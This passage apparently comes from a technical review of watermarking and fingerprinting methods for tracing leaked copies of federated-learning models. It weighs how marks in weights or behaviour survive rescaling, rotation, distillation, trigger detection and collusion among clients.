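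A more serious problem is that TraMark's tracing rule always produces a suspect. In the main experiments, each client's triggers are images of one handwritten digit, and a marked copy should put them in the class with the same number. The suspect is the client whose digit gets the highest score. An unrelated photo classifier that can't recognize handwriting might put every digit into class 3. It would then score 100% on client 3's triggers and 0% on all the others, exactly like a leaked copy. The owner could prevent this by giving each client triggers with a mixture of expected answers, and by testing unrelated models here too.

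In *EmbTracker* (2026), the server puts a different mark in each client's copy of a federated language model, and the owner can check for the mark by querying the copy. The method doesn't need the clients' cooperation, which they could refuse.

### Marks in weights and marks in behaviour

A thief who can change a model's weights without changing its outputs can erase a mark that the owner reads from the weights. Suppose a layer has two units with the scales g = (2, 1), and one row of the secret matrix is (1, −0.5). Their product is 1.5, so the corresponding bit of the fingerprint is positive. The thief multiplies the second unit's scale and offset by 8 and divides its outgoing weights by 8. If a ReLU follows the normalisation, the model's outputs stay the same, but the scales are now (2, 8), the product is −2, and the bit flips to negative.

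The thief can do this without the secret matrix. Setting every positive scale to 1 in the same way would leave nearly identical scales in every client's copy. An owner who kept the original could look for the missing factors in the outgoing weights and undo the change, unless the thief had trained the copy further. Shao and colleagues tested fine-tuning, compression, overwriting with a new fingerprint and tools for removing backdoors, but they didn't test any function-preserving change.

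Random rotations are just as destructive. Long and colleagues found that rotated weights have a cosine similarity of about 0 with the originals, so a mark at fixed positions in the matrix becomes unreadable. Rotation preserves the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along its main directions, but rescaling changes them. An owner who protects a model with hidden scalings or transforms would therefore erase such marks too.

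A mark in the model's behaviour survives all these changes because they don't alter the answers to the triggers. Such marks also survived much of the ordinary processing that their designers tried. Fine-tuning on a client's own data for 30 epochs hardly affected TraMark's success rate, and pruning lowered it only when the thief removed so many weights that accuracy fell too.

But a thief can distil the stolen model into a new one using ordinary inputs. The triggers never appear in that training, so the new model may not inherit the watermark. Tekgul and colleagues leave this attack out because it needs more data than they expect a client to have and lowers accuracy by more than five percentage points. Public data could weaken both reasons.

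A thief who runs the model as a service can also try to recognise the triggers and refuse to answer them. Tekgul and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, ten of whom pooled their data to train a detector. When all clients had similar data, the detector caught 94.7% of the triggers and wrongly rejected 2.5% of ordinary images. When the clients' data differed, as it usually does in practice, the detector wrongly rejected 19.7% of ordinary images, a rate few customers would accept.

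### Leakers who work together

When all clients receive the same mark, as in WAFFLE, colluding attackers gain mainly by pooling their data, which lets them retrain the model more thoroughly. Tekgul and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it removed the mark while lowering accuracy by less than five percentage points. Fine-tuning required half of all clients, and pruning required 40%. Neural Cleanse, a method that reconstructs likely triggers and trains the model to ignore them, also required 40% on MNIST but only 10% on CIFAR-10. The attack depends on how much data the attackers have, so joining under several names does not help, and one large client with more than 10% of the data might succeed alone.

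Clients who work together can also exploit individual marks, because their copies differ. In TraMark, the copies that two clients receive in the same round are identical except in the marked weights. Subtracting one copy from the other would show the clients where nearly all the marks are. They could then set those weights to zero or replace them with random numbers. The server chose weights that mattered little to the model, so this might not reduce accuracy much. The attacks that Xu and colleagues describe all start from one client's copy.

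Accomplices can also average their copies. With FedTracker, the average of two copies contains both fingerprints at roughly half strength, and the best match is probably still one of the two accomplices. Averaging more copies weakens each fingerprint further, until an innocent client may match best by chance. The owner should therefore require a minimum score before naming anyone, and should look for several high scores, not just the highest. Designers can also choose marks that remain readable after averaging. DeepMarks, an older method that Tekgul and colleagues mention, aims to resist collusion this way, but the owner has to read its marks from the weights.

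Before accusing anyone, the owner should also consider who else had the marked copy. The server creates every mark and could leak a client's copy itself. All the methods described here assume that the server is honest, but an accused client has no reason to accept that assumption. Tekgul and colleagues suggest registering the marks in advance with a time stamp to prove ownership. This shows that the owner did not invent the marks later, but it does not show whether the client or the server leaked the copy.
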